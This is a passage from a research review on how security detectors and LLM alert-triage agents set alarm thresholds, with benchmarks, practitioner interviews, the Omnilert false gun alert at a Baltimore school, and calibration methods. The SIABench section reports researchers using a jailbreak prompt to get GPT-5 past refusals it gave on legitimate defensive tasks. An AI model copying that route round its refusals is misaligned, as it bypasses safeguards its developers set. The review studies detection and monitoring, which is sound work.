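These experiments show that reward design can cause over-intervention, most clearly when it rewards an action regardless of the evidence. Whether the agent has also come to expect hostility remains unclear, because its actions alone can't show whether they resulted from its estimates of the threat or from the penalties in the reward.

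In most training episodes, an attacker is present from the first step, so an agent that acts as if it is under attack has learned something true about its simulator. This assumption becomes an error only when someone moves the agent to a network where attacks are less frequent.

Some agents explicitly classify who is on the network. Foley and colleagues built a controller that uses the first four steps to classify the attacker as one of two known types, then hands over to an agent trained against that type. One version can also output that there is no attacker. A simpler version checks only whether someone has scanned two different machines. If nobody has, it can't distinguish the second type of attacker from an ordinary user. Researchers could measure how often such a controller mistakes users for attackers, but the controller would still be classifying patterns of movement rather than motives.

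Researchers could separate an agent's estimates from its thresholds by training copies of it against the same attacker with different penalties for restoring a machine. They could then use linear probes, as Wu and Shi did with Gemma, to read each copy's internal estimate of how likely a machine is to be compromised. If the estimates matched but the copies restored machines at different rates, the penalty would have changed the threshold. A second set of copies, trained with the same penalty but different attack rates, would show whether frequent attacks inflate the estimates.

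Even an inflated estimate would be about the state of a machine, not a person's purpose. In these simulators, every intrusion is hostile and every user is harmless by design. The agent never meets an administrator whose unusual commands could be either sabotage or an urgent repair, so it has no ambiguous motives to misread.

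## Anomaly detectors and alert-triage agents tested on recorded network activity

Recorded network logs contain a lot of harmless activity that looks odd, which most simulated networks lack. Researchers have used these logs to test the anomaly detectors that raise alerts and the triage agents that sort them.

### How an anomaly detector learns what is normal

An anomaly detector learns from everyday activity and needs no examples of attacks. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes one for logins. The detector builds a baseline from two weeks of each user's records, including how often they log in, how often their logins fail, which computers they use and at what hours. It then measures how far each new day departs from that baseline and from the behaviour of similar users.

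An algorithm called an isolation forest combines these measurements into one score. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and a day that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. The operator chooses the alarm threshold, for example one that should produce about ten alerts a day.

This procedure doesn't consider whether anyone means harm. A finance team closing its books may use unfamiliar applications at unusual hours, and an intruder with a stolen password may behave much like the password's owner. Ghantasala and colleagues added five kinds of invented incident to real login records from Los Alamos and measured how often each kind scored higher than an ordinary day, where chance is 50 per cent. A misconfigured service that kept failing to log in, which isn't an attack, scored higher most often, at 99 per cent. The figure was 97 per cent for rapid password guessing, 70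 per cent for stolen credentials and 64 per cent for a slow, careful intruder.

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is harder to apply to intrusion detection than to many other tasks. According to Ghantasala and colleagues, Sommer and Paxson's reasons were that attacks are rare, mistakes have serious consequences and operators need an explanation for each alert. The results from Los Alamos suggest that the difficulty remains. The records include real attacks by a red team, a group that attacks a network to test its defences. The red team was active in 60 of the test period's 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day), or 0.46 per cent.

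The detector raised about 152 alerts over 16 days and caught seven of the 60 attack days, so about 95 per cent of its alerts were false. A simple rule that ranked days by the number of new computers a user had contacted was slightly better than the detector at separating attack days from harmless ones.

This detector flagged only about 1.1 per cent of harmless days. Its error rates imply a criterion of about 1.7, meaning that it required strong evidence to raise an alert, and a d′ of about 1.1, meaning that it was poor at telling attacks from other unusual behaviour. In practice, an even smaller share of its alerts would be real, because the experimenters kept every account the red team had used but only a tenth of the others. If the removed accounts were restored and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 200 would be real.

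*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares several kinds of detector in a simulated company. Signatures, fixed rules that match known attack patterns, found 73 per cent of incidents but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found no incidents and behaviour baselines found 7 per cent. The best method under that limit combined evidence from several sources, gave more weight to rare signals, and found 49 per cent. The same detector can therefore seem oversensitive or seem to miss attacks, depending on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

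### Detectors on company computers

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five anomaly detectors on data from computers that use a technology company's security services. These detectors record in a graph which program started another, opened a file or contacted an address, then look for unusual items. On one computer, the user's activities changed every day. The team trained the detectors on one day of that computer's data and tested them on the following week, when there were no attacks. Three of the five flagged more than 23 per cent of harmless items, a fourth flagged less than 12 per cent, and the fifth, Orthrus, flagged less than 1 per cent.

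Some false alarms came from activities that had appeared only rarely in training, such as a Windows process running more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new behaviour, such as when the user downloaded many images during an online meeting. A third group came from changes in details such as file names and internet addresses.

Orthrus had a low false-alarm rate, but it flagged only 9 of 31,729 malicious items in a real attack that took over cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, and none of the 16 in a case of data theft. Nodlink, one of the detectors with many false alarms, caught 86 per cent of the malicious items in the mining attack and flagged about 18 per cent of harmless ones. Those nearly 40,000 false alarms involved only 321 distinct programs or other entities, so an analyst would have far fewer separate things to investigate than there were alarms.

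A detector's baseline for normal activity can also be wrong from the start. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detector Magic on a Linux machine and tested it on a Windows one, it flagged 99 per cent of harmless items and 93 per cent of malicious ones, because almost everything was unfamiliar. The opposite problem can arise when an intruder is already present during training, as in the data-theft case, because the detector may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

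Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-alarm rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent by grouping similar processes and treating frequent ones as harmless. The same method could also hide repetitive attacks. In the mining attack, the 27,329 malicious items that Nodlink flagged came from only 112 entities.

Research data can make detectors look better than they are. In a widely used dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, over 96 per cent of processes had less than 20 per cent unfamiliar log entries, compared with only about 65 per cent of processes on a real computer. Language models that read such logs also do worse on harder data. In *HIDBench* (2026), when the test moved from an older DARPA dataset to a newer one, the average share of their alerts that were real fell from 84 to 24 per cent on one set of machines and from 78 to 7 per cent on another.

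### Five ways to investigate an alert

ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a language-model agent can decide which alerts to close. They replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, a security system that collects logs and raises alerts. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for related activity, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The correct answer stays hidden until scoring.

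All five methods in the study used GPT-4.1, a general model from April 2025, on the same 1,247 alerts. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches, then decides. ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises and revises its own decision, and Chain-of-Verification generates questions to check its decision before revising it. The table also includes AIDA, which the researchers designed after studying how the other five failed. The false-alarm counts, d′ and c are calculated from the reported scores.

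| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| ReAct | 116 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 69 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The five original methods missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of attack alerts. Their criteria were all well above zero, so they needed a lot of evidence before escalating. Chain-of-Verification had the worst results even though it used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

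The logs usually contained enough information to recognise an attack. At least one method caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and only three attack alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number. The researchers therefore examined the record of each investigation to see where it went wrong.

One failure was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0 and 27.6 per cent.

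Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18 per cent) were attacks. Attacks made up almost exactly the same share of the whole sample, so an empty search was almost no evidence of whether an alert was hostile. Closing these alerts was usually correct only because most alerts were harmless.

Self-review also did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into errors. Most of its changes were from closing to escalating, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 changes, it had found no new records, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. It switched almost equally often in each direction, 79 times from escalating to closing and 78 times the other way. It caught fewer attacks, down from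 121 to 67, and its false alarms rose from about 16 to 69.

The agents also failed to investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. They made about as many searches before closing as before escalating, but with four of the five methods, fewer searches succeeded before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Finding evidence may have prompted some escalations, but none of the methods required a fuller investigation before closing.

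### How AIDA decides

AIDA divides the investigation among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. An agent called the Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program, called the Executor, runs them and adds the results to a permanent record. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. The Strategist then commits to a proposed decision and cites its evidence.

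Another agent, the Adversary, sees that proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing information that could change it. The Judge then closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. To close an alert, the Judge needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it, and an empty search isn't enough by itself.

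Tsegai and colleagues illustrate the process with seven successful email logins by one employee within three minutes. The Strategist called them an attack with 95 per cent confidence because they looked scripted. The Adversary pointed out that every login had succeeded and had come from the same internal address, which would happen if an email program kept reconnecting. The Judge closed the alert. The Strategist's first answer resembles hostile attribution more than most errors in these tests do, because it treated ordinary behaviour as evidence of an intruder. But the Strategist had also been told in its instructions that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless event.

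AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts. It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, while the other methods escalated 8.5 to 14.0 per cent. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of the alerts, so AIDA's higher escalation rate does not indicate excessive suspicion. AIDA caught 84 more attacks than Direct-Prompt and raised 11 more false alarms. It also had a lower criterion and a higher d′, meaning that it escalated more readily and was better at distinguishing attacks from other alerts.

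The debate between agents did not produce the drop in misses. The Judge reversed the Strategist in 31 cases, all harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already identified all 218 attacks that AIDA caught. The later stages cut the Strategist's false alarms from 43 to 12. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system.

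Much of the gain probably comes from the Strategist's instructions, which include warnings that a search that finds nothing does not show that an alert is harmless, and that for scans the alert itself is often the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a web server. Two detection rules produced all 220, and neither produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who knew this could have beaten AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules, which would have caught all 220 with no false alarms. This approach would be unreliable on a network where broken links caused errors similar to those from the scans. AIDA caught 217 of the scan alerts but only one of the other five attack alerts, so the test provides little evidence about how well it detects more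 serious stages of an intrusion.

AIDA also did well in a second scenario with different attacks, catching 19 of the 20 attack-related alerts among 337 and raising two false alarms. Replacing GPT-4.1 with another model could change whether AIDA mostly missed attacks or mostly raised false alarms. On the 300-alert test, Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attacks but wrongly escalated about 31 of 246 harmless alerts, while GPT-OSS 120B wrongly escalated only about five but missed 21 attacks. Both models had the same instructions, so warning an agent that missed attacks are serious does not ensure that it will err towards escalating alerts.

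### SIABench and CORTEX

SIABench gives a more favourable picture of stronger models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents 135 alerts and asked whether each was real or false. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 network packets. The agent had to analyse the recording with standard tools, but it did not have to find the relevant traffic in a company's logs.

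| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts treated as real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 32 of 50 harmless alerts as harmless in one dataset and 14 of 30 in the other. Jajodia and colleagues suggest that it was biased towards treating alerts as real. Its combined results imply a criterion of about −0.4, which supports this because a negative criterion indicates a lean towards calling alerts real. But its d′, which measures how well it told attacks from harmless alerts, was only about 1.2. It also missed more attacks than any other model, which a low threshold alone would not explain.

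GPT-5 made no errors on 80 harmless alerts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). In a queue of 24,000 harmless alerts a day, that rate would produce about 1,080 false escalations. The smaller dataset contained only five real attacks, and every model caught four, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

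In the wider study, some requests to GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors. These were false alarms, since the tasks were legitimate defensive work. The team used a jailbreak prompt so that GPT-5 could complete every scenario.

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name on investigations from real companies. The system uses fixed rules for much of the decision about whether to escalate an alert. One agent chooses which checks to run, others gather evidence, and a final agent escalates the alert if the result of any check requires it. They reported a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single agent with the same tools.

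Escalating an alert whenever any check is positive is cautious, but it increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly escalated 10 per cent of harmless alerts, together they would escalate 27 per cent. CORTEX apparently reduced false alarms despite this rule, perhaps because each check applied narrow conditions. Some of those conditions could cause it to miss attacks. One check escalates malicious commands only if the user is an administrator, so an intruder using an ordinary employee's account could escape that check.

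The 14.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues define false positives as alerts that the system wrongly called non-actionable. Taken literally, those are missed threats. They report no separate miss rate. CORTEX may well have made better decisions overall, since its combined scores also rose, but the study does not establish where its alarm threshold lies. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a company in the field.

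### Why the tests disagree

The gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 shows that the strength of the model matters. It also matters whether the agent has to find the evidence itself. An agent in SIABench starts with a recording of the relevant traffic, while an agent in ALERT-BENCH can search in the wrong place and find nothing. Better searching would not have prevented every error, because even when Direct-Prompt found records, it closed more than a quarter of the attack alerts.

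Harmless cases also differ in difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 per cent of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be real. Some of the harmless alerts in one of SIABench's datasets came from audio and video traffic, which may be easier to recognise as harmless than an administrator's unusual but legitimate commands.

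GPT-4o-mini was over-suspicious, as were several anomaly detectors on a computer whose activities kept changing, but Orthrus and all five original methods in ALERT-BENCH were mainly not suspicious enough. These results therefore do not support the claim that security agents are generally over-suspicious. The triage tests also cannot show whether security training made an agent suspicious or trusting, because they used general models with instructions for the job. The anomaly detectors were trained for security work, but they learned from mostly normal activity instead of attacks, with no penalty for misses.

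Whether an agent seems over-suspicious can depend on what the analyst counts as a threat. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent were true attacks, 27 per cent were attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49 per cent were correct matches on legitimate activity. ALERT-BENCH counts scans as attacks, and many of the failed attempts in a real queue may be scans. If AIDA caught failed attempts as reliably as it caught attack alerts in that test, it would escalate about 27,000 of every 100,000 alerts. An analyst who wanted to know about every attempt would consider 97 per cent of those escalations correct, while one who cared only about successful attacks would consider about ten of them correct.

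## Reports from security staff and from deployed detectors

Tests on recorded data end with the system's verdict. Most of what we know about how people respond to alerts, and how false alerts affect the people under suspicion, comes from interviews and reports of individual incidents.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. One security chief said their main worry had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The ghosts were false alarms, and the newer fear is that a language model will wrongly dismiss an attack and nobody will check its answer.

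In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance on the model the highest risk rating. One manager expected it to develop gradually, with staff skipping one review because the model had been right so far, then skipping more until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also blamed time pressure, exhaustion and the model's ability to give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. A few admitted they did not always check its output.

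These interviews record what practitioners fear and don't measure how many attacks they missed. The researchers gave participants a list of five risks to rate, including over-reliance, and acknowledge that this may have made those risks seem more important, although participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw the list. Most participants worked in Western Europe, and people with a particular interest in language models may have been more likely to volunteer.

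Participants still saw false alarms. One manager's language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. The model correctly recognised a suspicious pattern but lacked information about the company's routine. Participants also saw models flag emails as phishing because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. Poor English may be a useful clue to phishing, but a model that relies on it could flag honest people writing in a second language on less evidence than it would need to flag native speakers. To find out, an operator would have to compare false-alarm rates for legitimate emails from the two groups.

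Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives, but they disagreed about how much harm a false alarm does. One analyst thought that locking an account by mistake was "not a big deal", since an administrator could unlock it the next day. A manager pointed out that isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain disrupts the business. If a missed intrusion is 1,000 times as bad as a needless lockout, and needlessly isolating a server is 100 times as bad as a lockout, the model should lock the account when the probability of an intrusion is above about 0.1 per cent, but isolate the server only when it is above about 9 per cent. A general instruction to lean towards false positives would therefore suit one of these actions much better than the other.

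The preference for false positives also depends on a person checking each flag, and the same practitioners worry that these checks will lapse. If analysts accept whatever the model decides, its false alarms will interrupt legitimate work and its misses will let attackers through. At least one company already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, according to its security chief. These alerts appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

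### What the 99 per cent figure counted

Writers on security alerts often say that 99 per cent of them are false positives. The number comes from the title of a study by Alahmadi and colleagues, who interviewed 21 practitioners in several organisations. It reflects how staff described their alarms, not an audit of logged alerts.

The figure is also a share of alarms, not of harmless events. When intrusions are rare, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it flags only a tiny share of harmless events, as in Axelsson's example.

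Practitioners call many alarms false when the detector has not made an error. Alahmadi and colleagues attributed most alarms described as false to benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. The definition greatly changes the false alarm rate. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues in the previous section, 99.99 per cent of alerts were false if only true attacks count, but the rule itself may have been wrong in at most about 24 per cent, because nearly all the rest were failed attempts or benign triggers.

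*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false positives as their main problem. The problems in that study included a mismatch between the metrics managers focused on and what analysts needed.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. The school's cameras were connected to gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company.

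Omnilert's monitoring staff saw the image first. A company spokesperson told Griffin (2025) that the staff forwarded it to the school system because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) begins when the alert arrived.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reaches the school system for review |
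| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty packet. The reviewers had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

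Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that 15 people, ten of them from the police department, had received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school system says that staff outside its safety department receive alerts for information only. The principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that doing this could cause someone to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

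Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will miss the cancellation. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1 per cent chance of missing it, at least one person would still believe the threat was real after about 14 per cent of cancelled alerts. The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app, and train staff twice a year.

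Omnilert's staff could reasonably forward a doubtful image when the only consequence was that someone else would look at it. Sending armed police requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake can endanger a child's life. The safety officials applied that higher threshold and cancelled the alert, but the principal could still reach the police with the original image. The inspector general said the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

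Such failures can account for most of the harm from false alarms even if they are rare. Suppose each false alert does one unit of harm by taking up reviewers' time, and one in 1,000 also leads to an armed stop that does 10,000 units of harm. The average false alert then does 11 units of harm, ten of them from armed stops. An operator who counted only the reviewers' time would set the threshold far too low.

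### What triggered the alert, and whether race played a part

The inspector general found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the crisp packet alone. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflectivity contributed. Omnilert's spokesperson had already blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. These accounts are compatible, since the packet could have helped create the apparent shape of a gun without being enough to trigger an alert by itself.

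Omnilert's spokesperson said the image looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert did not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so independent judges could not rate it. In a statement reported by the Baltimore Sun (2025), the company called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Both can be true if the system's designers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer guns.

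Allen is Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The investigation found no bias. The Baltimore Banner reports that the software analyses only a moving object, not a person's race or gender.

That explanation rules out the direct use of race, but a detector can still make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input, for example if guns and other objects are harder to tell apart against darker skin. A test for this would compare how often the system wrongly flags students of different races in similar circumstances, much as Correll and colleagues calculated separate criteria for Black and White men. The newspaper reports no such comparison. The inspector general's finding is evidence against deliberate targeting but does not show that error rates are equal.

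Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes the software was biased. He also questioned whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white. Tests of the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

The software looked for an object and did not estimate Allen's intent, so its mistake was not hostile attribution. But by the time the first officer arrived, the report had become one of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although three reviewers had looked at the image and found no threat. The published timeline does not show who chose those words. A detector that does not assess intent can still lead people to treat someone as hostile.

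### What the students allege

Allen and the three friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students' lawyers describe the claims in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) and on a case page called *Omnilert*.

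The school system's timeline confirms that reviewers cancelled the alert and that police came anyway. The students also allege that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation without checking whether the alert was still active. They say school officials knew the system regularly raised false alarms. They accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and an order stopping the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

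The students' account of the stop, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), is more detailed than the official timeline. They say that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them and found no weapons, and that one officer then remarked, "It's the Omnilert." If this is accurate, the officer may have been familiar with the system's false alarms, or may just have been naming the source of the call.

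The software also allegedly gave a 90 per cent probability that a gun was present. A single wrong answer cannot show that this score was miscalibrated, because a calibrated system would be wrong in about one in ten of the cases it rated at 90 per cent. We would need to know how often a gun was present across many alerts with similar scores. If only 1 per cent of them had involved guns, the odds implied by the score would have been about 900 times too high. Such an error could arise if guns were far more common in the training set than they are outside schools.

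### How often school gun alerts are false

The inspector general's report gives some idea of how common false alarms are. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it forwarded to Baltimore County's schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags required notifying the police.

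The students allege, citing the inspector general, that more than 99 per cent of the county's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was narrower, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a realistic toy gun may need no police response even though the software recognised the shape correctly. The county's figure, like security staff's 99 per cent, therefore depends on whether an alert counts as correct when it identifies the object accurately or only when it reveals a danger.

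The director of school safety in Charles County, also in Maryland, told Griffin that Omnilert had produced no false positives there. But he also described sending principals pictures of flagged children to identify, and contacting parents if the children had been playing with toy weapons. He apparently did not count those alerts as false. Charles County also sent alerts only to its security team, so no principal could act on one that the team had dismissed. The contrast between the two counties is therefore weak evidence of whether the software worked better in one of them.

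These figures don't measure how often the software flags harmless scenes. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received "thousands" of alerts but gives no exact total. If there were 5,000 over two years, that would be about seven a day across the district's 165 schools, or one per school roughly every 24 days. The system covers at least 7,000 cameras, so any one camera would rarely trigger an alert, even if almost all the alerts were false.

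News reports cannot fill this gap, because most cancelled alerts never reach the news. They do show that the Kenwood incident was not the only false alarm to bring police to a school. A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, as WMAR reports in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

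Misses are even harder to count, since nobody normally learns about a gun that a camera failed to detect. Matthews describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student alleges that Omnilert was running but did not detect the gunman's weapon before he fired, and that the company did not adequately disclose how camera position, distance, lighting and visibility limit detection. No court has established these claims. If they are true, the same product caused harm through a false alarm in one place and a miss in another, so neither a lower nor a higher threshold would be an obvious improvement.

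### A detector that stayed in testing

Staff at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania found a similar weakness in a weapons detector before they relied on it. The school was helping to train the detector, Wi-AI, which is made by CurvePoint, a spinoff of Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals. The software, which uses no cameras, looks for patterns it associates with concealed weapons.

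TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school switched it off and kept its existing walk-through detectors. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not a working deployment. The district will get its money back, and its superintendent is open to testing the technology again.

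These mistakes suggest poor discriminability, because the system confused weapons with things students carry every day. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it might have let more real weapons through. TechSpot gives no count of either error, so we cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the threshold was also too low.

The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, which would have let it use Wi-AI as its main security system. The superintendent said the results were "not near 95%". Even reaching that target would not have shown that the system was useful. If 1,000 unarmed students arrived each morning and the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, staff would have 50 false alarms a day.

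## Methods for setting and checking an alarm threshold

An operator can often fix a badly placed threshold without retraining the detector. To do this, the operator needs labelled examples that the detector did not see in training, an estimate of how common threats are, and a judgment of how much harm false alarms and missed threats each do.

### Correcting the scores, then applying the costs

The operator starts by recalibrating the scores on the labelled examples. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T, chosen to fit those examples. If T is above 1, the scores move towards 50 per cent. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted a temperature to each of six general language models acting as content moderators. All six were overconfident, and their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a score of 99 per cent becomes about 62 per cent.

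This recalibration reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it changed none of their decisions, because every score stayed on the same side of 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85 per cent of harmless items. To correct a general lean towards flagging, the recalibration must also add a constant to the log-odds. That constant can also remove the inflation caused by cost-weighted training, so that the costs are not counted twice.

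The next step is Elkan's correction for the base rate. In terms of probabilities, if p is the recalibrated score, π the share of threats in the labelled examples and π′ the real share, the corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives this formula from Bayes' theorem.

The operator accounts for the relative harm of misses and false alarms only at this point, by comparing p′ with the decision threshold. Suppose 20 per cent of the labelled examples are threats, but only 1 per cent of real inputs are, and T is 2. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent.

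| Raw score | Recalibrated | Corrected for base rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 29% | flag |
| 90% | 75% | 11% | flag |
| 80% | 67% | 7.5% | pass |

Correcting a score for the real base rate does not remove errors already in the score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that an error in the log-odds stays the same size, so odds that were double the correct value remain double. The real base rate is also hard to measure when threats are rare. If one input in 1,000 is a threat, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about ten threats, but it could contain four or 17 by chance.

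None of these steps changes how a detector ranks its inputs, so none can improve its ability to tell attacks from harmless inputs. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, recalibrated Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta, and tested it on 47,611 prompts from four collections. Before recalibration, the model missed 93 per cent of attacks at a threshold of 50 per cent and rated the missed ones, on average, 1.1 per cent likely to be attacks. Recalibration raised that average to 29 per cent, but the model still missed all of these attacks at the same threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, but an equivalent threshold on the original scores would have caught the same attacks with the same false alarms.

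### Guaranteeing a limit on one error

Some operators would rather set a maximum error rate than estimate probabilities and consequences. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested uses this approach. As a language model produces an answer, a second model repeatedly scores how safe the answer looks so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which is the only part the operator calibrates.

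To limit misses to a share ε, the operator takes n labelled unsafe answers and counts the number k that a threshold would miss. The operator then chooses the least sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100 unsafe answers and a 5 per cent limit on misses, the threshold can miss up to four of them. With fewer than 19 unsafe answers, no threshold qualifies under that limit. A 1 per cent limit requires at least 99 unsafe answers. If one event in 1,000 is a threat, an operator who labels events at random would need to label about 99,000 to find that many. The same rule can limit false alarms if it is applied to labelled safe answers instead.

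This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that violates the limit. A stricter version keeps the chance of such a set below a chosen level, such as 10 per cent, but requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both versions assume that the labelled examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. Neither version limits the share of alarms that are false.

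In tests on mathematical answers and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limits, but how many failures they caught depended on the scores they used. With the same guaranteed false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent, a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90 per cent of wrong answers (a d′ of roughly 1.8), while a monitor using the answering model's own word probabilities caught about half (a d′ of roughly 0.5).

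A tight limit on misses can cause many false alarms when discriminability is low. If the scores form two bell curves with a d′ of 2, limiting misses to 5 per cent means flagging 36 per cent of harmless inputs, and limiting them to 1 per cent means flagging 63 per cent. With a d′ of 4, the 1 per cent limit means flagging only about 5 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues also saw many false alarms when they set a low limit on misses.

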